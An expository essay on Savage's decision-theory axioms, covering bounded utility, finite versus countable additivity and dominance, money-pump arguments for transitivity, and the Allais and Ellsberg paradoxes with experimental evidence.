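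We can improve *f* slightly by having it yield the second consequence rather than the first when the first toss lands heads. The improved act must be better than *f*, because it is better on an event with probability one half and the same everywhere else. But *f* is better than every consequence that the improved act could yield, so by P7 *f* is at least as good as the improved act, which is a contradiction. The same argument in reverse shows that utility has a lower limit.

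An agent that values each additional life saved as much as the one before, without limit, therefore can't satisfy all of Savage's axioms. One could treat this as a reason to give up P7 instead. P1 to P6 still give expected utility for every act with finitely many consequences.

### The theorem and its uniqueness claims

The complete theorem applies when every set of states is an event. An agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 exactly when there are a probability *P*, which can divide every event in any proportion, and a bounded utility *u*, which is not the same for all consequences, such that the agent ranks acts by

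$$\int_S u(f(s))\,dP(s).$$

Only the zero and unit of the utility are a matter of choice, so the alternatives to *u* are the functions

$$u^*(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

The cook's utilities could run from 32 to 212 instead of 0 to 100, just as a temperature can be in Fahrenheit or Celsius. So we can't meaningfully say that one consequence has twice the utility of another, but we can compare the sizes of two improvements.

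The theorem also makes *P* unique, but only if utility doesn't vary with the state, as the rescaling of the cook's utilities showed. In his 1971 letter to Savage, Aumann gave the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks she has an even chance, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage conceded that the difficulty was serious, but replied that he could contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health. That would give the husband the same consequence in both states, though it is hard to see what we could learn from his preference about it.

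Suppose instead that the husband is indifferent between the two bets, and that all his other choices fit a probability of one half for survival and a utility *u* that doesn't depend on the state. As with the cook, a second description fits his choices just as well.

| | She survives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first description | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility of *x*, first description | *u*(*x*) | *u*(*x*) |
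| Probability, second description | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Utility of *x*, second description | 2*u*(*x*) | 2*u*(*x*)/3 |

If an act yields *x* when she survives and *y* when she dies, its expected utility is the same either way:

$$\tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 u(y) \;=\; \tfrac14 \cdot 2u(x) + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 u(y).$$

On the second description, the husband thinks that his wife will probably die, and any gain is worth three times as much to him if she lives. Only the product of probability and utility affects his choices, so we could replace one half with any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 and adjust the utilities to compensate. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) reports Edi Karni's 2017 argument that Savage's postulates are compatible with state-dependent utilities.

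Which description we use makes no difference to our predictions of the husband's bets. A doctor who wants to know whether the husband has understood the prognosis would do better to ask him than to infer it from his bets.

### When a better act has the same expected utility

Savage's probabilities are finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Most of modern probability theory also assumes countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite sequences of such events.

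Savage's axioms do not include countable additivity, and they rule it out when the states form an infinite list. The axioms imply that any event with positive probability contains a part with half that probability. A single state has no smaller part except the empty event, so it must have probability 0. If probabilities added over infinite sequences of disjoint events, the whole list would have probability 0 + 0 + 0 + ... = 0 instead of 1.

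The lottery that draws a whole number without favouring any has a probability of this kind. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, constructs it by taking a fair draw from the numbers 1 to *n* and letting *n* grow. In the limit, the even numbers have probability 1/2, the multiples of seven have probability 1/7, and the powers of two, like every finite set, have probability 0.

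Suppose act *f* yields a utility of 1/*n* if the number drawn is *n*, and act *g* yields 0 whatever happens. Act *f* is better than *g* in every state, so *g* is dominated. But the first hundred numbers together have probability 0, so the utility of *f* is less than 1/100 with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to the first thousand numbers, the first million, and so on, so the expected utility of *f* is smaller than every positive number and must be 0. An agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms is therefore indifferent between *f* and *g*.

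Stinchcombe traces this version of the example to Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish in 1983. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that the problem is widespread, appearing when the range of utilities is rich enough (containing an interval suffices) and the probability is, loosely speaking, one that somebody could construct. The agent is then willing to exchange an act for another that is certain to turn out worse. Wakker also found that the agent never strictly prefers the dominated act, and that the failure disappears among acts with finitely many possible consequences.

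In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, Li (2026) presents a general theorem, proved with Jingni Yang, for the case where the possible consequences form an interval of real numbers. If there are countably many states, no preference can satisfy both P1 to P7 and strict dominance, which requires preferring an act that is at least as good in every state and better throughout some non-null event. Li contrasts this theorem with the specific examples of Wakker and Stinchcombe, but for countably many states the contrast is limited, because Stinchcombe had already remarked in a footnote that his example works for any probability that allows arbitrarily fine divisions.

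With uncountably many states, the argument needs a non-null event that splits into an infinite sequence of null events. One can then attach ever smaller improvements to the successive pieces, as with 1/*n*, without changing the expected utility. It is no longer enough that single states are null, since a point chosen at random on a line segment has probability 0 of being any particular point, and that probability is countably additive on all the sets that have a length.

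Whether such a split must exist depends on set theory. Wakker's note on misunderstandings about Savage states that if every set of states is an event, the continuum hypothesis (that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers) rules out countable additivity. He adds that even without the hypothesis, nobody could construct a countably additive probability of the kind Savage needs. Li relies on the axiom of constructibility, a stronger assumption that admits only sets built up in stages by explicit definitions. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove either assumption, so a defender of Savage can consistently reject both.

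### What the repair costs

The usual repair is to treat as events only the sets of states in a σ-algebra, a family that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any infinite sequence of them. Wakker points out that Savage's proof still works on such a family, and that Savage seems to have treated all sets as events mainly to spare readers the measure theory. Restricting events in this way makes countable additivity possible but doesn't guarantee it.

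To guarantee countable additivity, Abdellaoui and Wakker add a condition called set continuity. It applies to any prize *x*, worse consequence *y*, and act *f* that the agent prefers to *y*. If each event in a sequence is contained in the one before, and no state belongs to all of them, then at some point in the sequence the agent must prefer *f* to a bet that gives *x* if the event occurs and *y* otherwise. The number lottery violates this condition. No number belongs to all of the events "more than 10", "more than 100", "more than 1,000" and so on, but each event has probability 1, so a bet on any of them is as good as the prize itself.

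Countable additivity restores strict dominance. Suppose *f* is better than *g* throughout some non-null event. That event is the union of the sets of states where the improvement in utility is more than 1, more than 1/2, more than 1/3, and so on. At least one of these sets must have positive probability, since otherwise countable additivity would make the whole event null. The improvement therefore adds a positive amount to the expected utility.

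The theory can no longer describe a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, which de Finetti thought a reasonable person could believe in. P6 now requires uncountably many states, and some sets of those states have no probability, so the agent has no ranking for acts that depend on them. Stinchcombe observes that the restriction never prevents anyone from changing an act in a single state. Li considers the loss more serious, because some philosophers want the theory to rank every possible act. But the cook couldn't perform 33 of the 36 acts in his table, and losing acts that nobody could specify seems minor by comparison.

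Stinchcombe prefers to add states, treating the original ones as part of a larger set on which the probability is countably additive. Every original event keeps its probability. In the number lottery, the new states lie, roughly speaking, beyond all the whole numbers. They have all the probability, and *f* and *g* yield the same utility there. On this account, the agent was right to be indifferent, and the original list of states was incomplete. But the larger set can have peculiar mathematical properties, and some of its subsets again have no assigned probability.

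*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists other ways to block the failure: adding dominance as an axiom, or restricting the acts, the consequences or the states. Restricting the acts to those with finitely many consequences is probably enough for any agent that can distinguish only finitely many results. But Savage's seven axioms do not by themselves protect against dominated choices, so anyone who recommends expected utility for that purpose needs one of these additions.

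## Transitivity: assumed, not derived

Savage's theorem assumes in P1 that an agent's preferences are transitive, so it gives no reason to think that they are. Every expected-utility maximiser has transitive preferences because it ranks acts by a single number, but Savage used transitivity to construct that number. Anyone who doubts that an agent's preferences are transitive can therefore also doubt that the number exists.

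### What follows from P1

P1 requires transitivity only of the relation "at least as preferred as", but it follows that indifference is transitive, and with P2, so is preference conditional on an event *E*. Suppose that $f \sim g$ and $g \sim h$. Then $f \succsim g \succsim h$ gives $f \succsim h$, and the same chain in reverse gives $h \succsim f$, so $f \sim h$. Conditional preference is transitive because P2 lets us give all the acts the same consequences outside *E* and then apply P1 to them.

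The proof for likelihood is similar. Suppose that an agent considers *A* at least as likely as *B*, and *B* at least as likely as *C*. Since the choice of prize doesn't matter, we can use one pair of consequences $x \succ y$ for both comparisons:

$$x_A y \succsim x_B y \quad\text{and}\quad x_B y \succsim x_C y.$$

P1 then gives $x_A y \succsim x_C y$, so the agent considers *A* at least as likely as *C*. If an agent would rather bet on *A* than on *B*, on *B* than on *C*, and on *C* than on *A*, no assignment of probabilities fits its preferences.

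### The money pump

The best-known independent argument for transitivity comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). In its example, a department head offers Mr S a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr S prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because each time the better title outweighs the extra $500. But he prefers assistant professor to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the title.

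Davidson and colleagues objected that Mr S can't choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. They also told a story, which they credited to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, in which the department head charges for every change of contract. Suppose Mr S starts with the full professorship and each change costs one dollar.

| Trades made | Contract he holds | Total paid |
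|---|---|---|
| 0 | full professor | $0 |
| 1 | assistant professor | $1 |
| 2 | associate professor | $2 |
| 3 | full professor | $3 |

If paying a dollar never reverses his preferences, he prefers each row to the one above it, so he accepts every trade. He ends with his original contract and three dollars less, which is a dominated result.

Hammond points out in *Rationality in Economics* that the department head can extract unlimited amounts only if Mr S's willingness to pay doesn't shrink towards zero. It might well shrink, or the cycle might break, as he gets poorer and cares more about his salary. But a single round is enough to leave him worse off than he needed to be.

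### An agent that looks ahead

Critics such as the philosopher Frederic Schick replied that Mr S would foresee the loss and refuse to trade. The argument has to allow for this foresight, because someone who knows more than we do can take our money even if we are perfectly rational. Mr S's loss therefore counts against his preferences only if he knew about all the offers in advance.

Suppose he does know, and reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept the third trade, since he prefers the full professorship to the associate one even at an extra dollar. So if he accepted the second trade, he would end up with the full professorship, having paid $3. He would rather keep the assistant professorship, having paid $1, so he would refuse the second trade. That makes the first trade safe, and he accepts it. He has paid one dollar for a job he prefers, and nobody has exploited him. In the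 usual version of the objection, he refuses the first trade.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), showed that this defence fails against a persistent exploiter. The department head again makes three offers, but if Mr S refuses one, the head repeats it at the next stage. Mr S's final position then depends only on how many trades he makes, and he prefers each row of the table to the one before, so he will accept the last offer whatever happened earlier. At the second stage, accepting therefore means one more trade in total than refusing, so he accepts there too. At the first stage, he expects three trades if he accepts and two if he refuses, so he accepts and makes all three trades, even though he foresees the outcome.

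This reasoning assumes that Mr S would trust himself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. He might instead expect that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that he would then make more mistakes by refusing both later offers, so he would keep the assistant professorship. Refusing the first offer would lead to the associate professorship, which he prefers, so he refuses. He can consistently think himself rational, because he predicts mistakes only after a step he doesn't take.

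Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) by asking for the money first. Mr S holds the full professorship and knows he will receive up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the process.

1. Pay one dollar and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange the full professorship for the associate one, free of charge.
3. Exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, free of charge.

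Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Mr S would then still trust his own judgement when he received the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, he would accept the third and become an assistant professor. But he prefers to be an associate professor, so he must accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate professorship, and he would rather pay a dollar and remain a full professor. So it was not rational to refuse the first offer. He pays to keep a job he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

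The argument requires Mr S to trust his own rationality only at points he can reach by rational choices. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had already found a similar sequence in which the agent passes up free money instead of paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer sequence in which the first offer costs $1,000,000.02 and each later one is a cent cheaper. Mr S accepts the first offer if a difference of one cent never reverses his preferences, however much he is paying.

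Tom Dougherty devised a pump that needs no backward reasoning. The agent owns one unit of each of three goods and prefers to make each trade whatever it does about the other trades. But the pump works only if the goods come in units and the value of an extra unit doesn't depend on how many the agent already has. Mr S can't hold three professorships at once, so it wouldn't work on him.

### What the pump assumes

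*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets out the assumptions behind the upfront pump. Two of them seem mild. The first is that an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another must be willing to pay some small amount to get the thing it prefers. The second is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.

Another assumption is that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still obtain. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this in favour of resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and sticks to it. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related objection. Mr S could plan to refuse all three offers and keep his contract and his dollar. But at the third offer he would have to turn down a job he prefers, even though no further offers can follow. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute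 agent escapes the pump, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness.

Gustafsson also assumes that if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. It then doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets a money pump, and he says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. His argument therefore gives us little basis for predicting how an agent will behave. An agent that never meets a money pump loses nothing by having cyclic preferences, so it has no losses to learn from.

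Even Rabinowicz doubts that exploitable preferences must be irrational. He compares them to the beliefs of someone who has good evidence that he will be brainwashed into being too sceptical about something. He may be right not to trust his future opinion, yet a bookmaker can offer him bets now and later that together guarantee a loss. If well-founded beliefs can be exploitable, perhaps well-founded preferences can be too. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and denied that arguments from sequences of trades have any force. Rabinowicz disputes this view in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*.

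### Differences too small to notice

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a man likes black tea and dislikes milky tea, and someone adds milk to his cup one molecule at a time. He can't taste a single molecule, so he is indifferent between the tea before and after each addition. If his indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between black tea and a cup that is mostly milk.

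In 1956 Duncan Luce proposed describing such people with a semiorder, in which an agent prefers one option to another only if the first option's value exceeds the second's by more than a fixed threshold. Strict preference is still transitive in a semiorder, but indifference isn't.

The pumps described so far don't work on the tea drinker, because he has no strict cycle. Davidson and colleagues argued that he would still exchange black tea for milky tea through a series of swaps, each of which he is indifferent to, and that this is inconsistent with thinking black tea better. He could refuse to swap, since indifference gives him no reason to trade. But suppose he receives a cent with each addition of milk too small to taste. He now prefers every swap, and after three hundred of them he has three dollars and a cup of tea he can't stand. If he would gladly return the three dollars for black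 tea, his preferences form a strict cycle.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a more extreme case in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has a thousand settings above zero. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems better to take the money. At the highest setting he is in such pain that he would return his whole fortune to go back to zero. Quinn thought these preferences quite natural. He advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

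Defenders of transitivity reply that a person can accept that two things differ in value without being able to perceive the difference. Gustafsson suggests a way to detect it indirectly. Someone may be unable to distinguish coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, but able to distinguish one from three. He can then tell the first two cups apart by comparing each with the third, which tastes different from only one of them. An agent that makes such comparisons could notice differences between neighbouring settings on Quinn's device.

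This answer seems good for an agent that cares about how much pain it will be in, but weaker for one that cares only about changes it can feel. If we predict choices by assuming transitive preferences, we will be wrong only about the tea drinker's choices between nearly identical cups. But we will expect the man with the device to stop at some setting, when a man who considers each step separately will go all the way to the highest one.

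### Comparing options in several respects

Mr S's cycle arises because he weighs rank against salary differently when the gap in salary is large. Deciding by a majority of respects can also produce cycles, and Rabinowicz shows that even a much less controversial rule can. He uses an example of George Schumm's, in which someone chooses between boxes of Christmas-tree ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The chooser prefers one box to another if it is noticeably better in one colour and not noticeably different in the others. Suppose we score the shades as follows, and the chooser can't see a difference of one point.

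| Box | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He prefers Y to X for its blue ball, Z to Y for its green ball, and X to Z for its red ball. An agent that added up the scores would be indifferent between the boxes, since each totals six.

Rabinowicz also questions the claim that a cycle makes rational choice impossible. A preference between two boxes concerns which one the person would choose if only those two were available. He may still have a sensible way to choose among all three, such as regarding them as equally good. Hammond similarly objects that the money pump doesn't show why preferences between pairs should determine choices from larger sets. But having a way to choose among all three doesn't protect him from the pumps, because each offer is a choice between two things.

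### Describing the cycle away

Another defence of transitivity is that an apparent cycle results from describing the options too coarsely. If Mr S values a job differently on Monday and on Friday, Davidson and colleagues count it as two alternatives. Gintis and Helbing (2015), in *Homo Socialis*, give the example of Alice, who prefers steak to fish in most restaurants but fish to steak in a restaurant that also serves lobster, because the fish there is probably fresher. Her choices are consistent once we distinguish fresh fish from fish that may not be fresh.

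If we can always remove a cycle of preferences by dividing outcomes more finely, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice. Suppose that a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. We can remove the cycle by treating "home when he could have gone to Rome" and "home when he could have gone mountaineering" as different outcomes.

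John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps the man thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing a mountain. If it is rational to care about cowardice, we may distinguish staying at home when he could be climbing from staying at home when he couldn't, and the cycle disappears. The cycle remains if his only objection is to the different list of alternatives.

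Gustafsson uses a similar rule to block an escape from the upfront pump. Mr S could refuse the first offer because he hates paying for a contract he could have kept for nothing, and would rather be an associate professor than do so. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this difference, so we may not include it in the outcome. But many people mind being made fools of, and it isn't obvious that they are irrational.

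Broome's limit makes transitivity a real constraint, but we have to decide which preferences are rational before we can tell whether an agent's preferences are transitive. Savage wanted to test an agent's consistency without judging its tastes. The limit also causes problems for prediction, because an unfamiliar agent may care about differences that we consider irrelevant.

### Sugden's doubt

Savage's own framework also limits redescription, as Sugden (1991) argues in *Rational Choice*. His example is Cathy, whose choices depend on regret, the pain of comparing what she got with what she would have got from the option she turned down. To use invented numbers, suppose she can choose between bets on a fair die.

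| Bet | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| *g* | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| *h* | £30 | £10 | £20 |

If she chooses *f* over *g*, she may miss out on £10, but if she chooses *g*, she may miss out on £20. Missing out on £10 is twice as likely. If missing out on £20 hurts more than twice as much as missing out on £10, she prefers *f* to *g*. For the same reason, she prefers *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*.

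The cycle would disappear if we described the outcomes in terms such as "£10, having turned down £20". Sugden points out that Savage can't allow this, because his agent must be able to choose between any two acts, and nobody could offer Cathy a choice between "*f*, having turned down *g*" and "*f*, having turned down *h*". Sugden concludes that within Savage's theory, transitivity is not a requirement of rationality. Broome responds by treating preferences between such options as judgements about which is better. That may save transitivity, but it gives up Savage's plan of identifying preferences from decisions.

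Sugden also doubts that rational agents need an ordering. On David Hume's view, reason only serves our desires, and a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief. Whether someone's desires rank all her options is then a fact about her psychology. Sugden imagines Jane, who can't decide between £10 for certain and a 1 in 1,024 chance of £15,000. She still can't decide if the certain sum is £10.01, though she clearly prefers £10.01 to £10. If we call her indecision indifference, she violates transitivity, and if we don't, she violates completeness. She hasn't made a factual or logical mistake in either case.

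Sugden tentatively offers Savage a different conception of rationality, in which making a choice commits a person to reasons that determine it. Two choices are then inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both. Sugden regards having such reasons for every choice as an ideal and leaves open whether anyone can attain it.

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons had less difficulty here, because they assumed that people reduce all pleasures and pains to a single quantity and try to maximise it. Complete and transitive preferences follow from that assumption. The assumption is a claim about how a particular kind of agent works, so evidence about the agent can support or refute it. If an agent gives each option a fixed score and always chooses the highest, we can expect its choices to be transitive even if it has never been exposed to a money pump. We can't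 assume the same of an agent that, like Mr S, compares options two at a time and weights some aspects of them more than others.

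## The sure-thing principle and the choices of Allais and Ellsberg

Savage's businessman buys the property without waiting for the election result, because he would buy it whichever party won. Savage thought that people accept this reasoning more readily than any other principle of decision, except perhaps ordering. The reasoning fails if buying the property could affect the election, but Savage's table of states excludes that. P2 replaces the businessman's principle in the theory. It is stronger because it also excludes agents for whom the value of an act's outcome in one state depends on its outcomes in other states.

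### What P2 adds

Suppose a traveller has won a holiday, and a coin toss may decide whether he goes to the beach or the mountains. He likes both equally but wants to know in advance what to pack, so he prefers a fixed destination, whichever it is, to letting the coin decide. This violates P2, because where he wants heads to lead depends on where tails leads.

The traveller does not break the version of the informal principle that Liu (2017) examines in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*. In this version, an agent prefers one act to another given heads only if it prefers that act whatever outcome the two acts share on tails. The traveller has no such preference between the beach and the mountains, so reasoning by cases cannot begin and the principle does not apply to him. Liu proves that P2 implies the informal principle, and uses preferences like the traveller's to show that the converse is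 false.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that, for agents with complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a condition about improvements. If changing an act on one event would improve it, and so would changing it on a separate event, then making both changes must improve it. Suppose the traveller will go to the beach on heads and to the mountains on tails. Going to the mountains on heads instead would be an improvement, and so would going to the beach on tails. But making both changes only swaps the destinations and leaves him no better off, so his preferences violate the condition.

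Baccelli and Hartmann think P2 is most attractive as a normative principle when we state it this way. The traveller still seems sensible. Savage could reply that we have described the acts too coarsely, because a holiday with the right clothes and a holiday with the wrong ones are different consequences. That reply is less convincing when the consequences are sums of money.

### Allais's lottery tickets

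The French economist Maurice Allais presented his choices at a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, which Savage attended. We can describe them using a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
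| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they would rather have $500,000 for certain than run a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10% chance of $2,500,000 seems much better than an 11% chance of $500,000.

In each pair, the two gambles pay the same amount on tickets 12 to 100, so under P2 that column can't affect the preference. Without it, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. An agent that prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

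No utility function fits the usual pair of choices. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the agent's probabilities for the three columns. If it maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

$$(p_1+p_2+p_3)\,u(\$500{,}000) > p_1 u(\$0) + p_2 u(\$2{,}500{,}000) + p_3 u(\$500{,}000).$$

The $p_3$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$(p_1+p_2)\,u(\$500{,}000) > p_1 u(\$0) + p_2 u(\$2{,}500{,}000).$$

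Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 gives the opposite inequality once we cancel $p_3u(\$0)$ from both sides. The two preferences therefore contradict each other.

Since the proof allows any utility function, we can't explain the choices by supposing that each extra dollar matters less to a rich person. The proof also allows any probabilities, so an agent that suspects the draw is unfair still contradicts itself, provided it has the same suspicions in both choices.

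### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which the agent doesn't know the odds, as it does in Allais's lottery. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent draws one ball and wins $100 if the ball is the right colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
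| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. P2 rules out this pair of preferences because the first two bets pay the same as each other on yellow, and so do the last two.

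If the agent had a single probability *P* for the colour of the ball, the first preference would mean that $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. The second would mean that

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and therefore that $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. No probability satisfies both.

Suspicion of the experimenter does not explain these choices either. Someone who suspects that the urn contains few black balls should bet on red, but then also on "red or yellow". The choices make sense only if he thinks that the contents of the urn depend on which bets he is offered, and Savage's framework doesn't allow the state to depend on that.

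### How often people choose this way

Evidence on Allais's choices is plentiful but mixed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the usual pattern a fragile finding. A preprint by Blavatskyy and colleagues lists the results of each experiment, including those by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016). Huck and Müller tested students and a representative sample of the Dutch population. In the table, "usual violation" means choosing as Allais expected, and "reverse violation" means choosing the counterparts of Gambles 2 and 3.

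| Experiment | People | Obeyed P2 | Usual violation | Reverse violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, the same prizes, with the gambles split into stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch population, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch population, real prizes up to about $28 | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
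| Huck and Müller, students, real prizes up to about $28 | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, real prizes up to about $23 | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

People who chose at random would obey P2 half the time and violate it equally often in each direction. Random choice therefore can't explain Conlisk's first result, in which the usual violation was six times as common as the reverse. But the pattern disappeared when he presented the same gambles in stages, and it almost disappeared among Huck and Müller's students when the prizes were small and real. Large prizes are nearly always imaginary, so it is hard to separate the effect of the amount from the effect of paying people.

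The last row counts against Savage too, since a reverse violation also breaks P2. In Allais's version, the riskier gamble gives a 10% chance of the best prize and only a 1% chance of nothing. In this experiment by Baillon and colleagues, those chances were 20% and 25%. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that reverse violations are more common when the two chances are closer.

Allais also devised a related pair of choices. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides every chance of winning by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that random error could produce this pattern. Dividing the chances by four brings the options closer in value, so people who make mistakes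 choose more evenly between them. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) disputes this conclusion and finds that the effect is still highly prevalent.

Formenti cites two surveys, from 1992 and 2015, as evidence that people avoid unknown odds in many settings. Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve reported an exception in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (2012). They varied the number of red balls to find when people became indifferent between the bets. To their surprise, treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted the choices better than any rival theory, and aversion to unknown odds was only a secondary effect.

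### Savage corrects an error

Savage himself at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then arranged the gambles by ticket number and saw that his choice within each pair made no difference if the winning number was above 11. If it was 11 or below, both pairs offered the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

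Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error", and compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage changed his mind about Gambles 3 and 4 instead of Gambles 1 and 2, since P2 only requires the two preferences to match. He did so because of his answer to the question about the first eleven tickets. Someone who would instead take the ten-in-eleven chance should switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Pawitan and Lee also argue that P6 and P7 support preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, at least in spirit, and conclude that Savage had no rational basis for the change. But P6 only requires that *some* division of the states be fine enough to leave a preference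 unchanged, and one ticket in a hundred may be too large.

Savage's reversal supports P2 only if other people would do the same after thinking it over, so Shafer seems right that the normative argument depends on facts about people. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen and asked them to choose again. The usual violation remained the most common response. A later version with 147 paid subjects had a similar result. The share violating P2 was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments. Just over half of those who had violated P2 switched to obeying it, but more than a third of those who had obeyed it were persuaded by Allais's argument.

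Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) is more favourable to Savage. They first asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of these people then violated it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices, 16% gave up the axiom, and the rest did neither. People seem to like the principle in general, but many like it less when they see what it implies for a particular choice.

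Pawitan and Lee recount that experts were also divided when Ellsberg tried his choices on economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed P2. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey (the source of the money-pump story) violated it cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate it but felt guilty. Savage was among those dismayed to find that they wanted to violate it.

### Do consequences that never happen matter?

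Samuelson gave the standard defence of P2 in 1952. Two goods can affect each other's value when a person consumes them together, as lemon and tea do. But only one ticket wins, so nobody receives the prizes from two different tickets together. The prize on ticket 50 should therefore not affect which prize one wants on ticket 5.

Allais replied that a person chooses a whole gamble before the draw, and that a reasonable person can care about features of the whole, such as how widely the prizes are spread. Certainty and risk are also features of the whole gamble, not of any single ticket. Gamble 1 is certain because all its tickets pay the same, and it stops being certain if tickets 12 to 100 are changed to pay nothing.

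A compromise is to include the disappointment in the consequence. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 may be far worse than winning nothing in a gamble one would probably have lost anyway. Suppose that winning nothing has utility −200 after turning down the certain prize and 0 otherwise, $500,000 has utility 100, and $2,500,000 has utility 120. The expected utilities of the four gambles are then 100, 99, 11 and 12, and the usual choices maximise expected utility. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalises this approach for the choices between $3,000 and $4,000. These choices violate the counterpart of P2 for known probabilities if an outcome is just what a person receives, but not if it also includes what he would have received from the other option.

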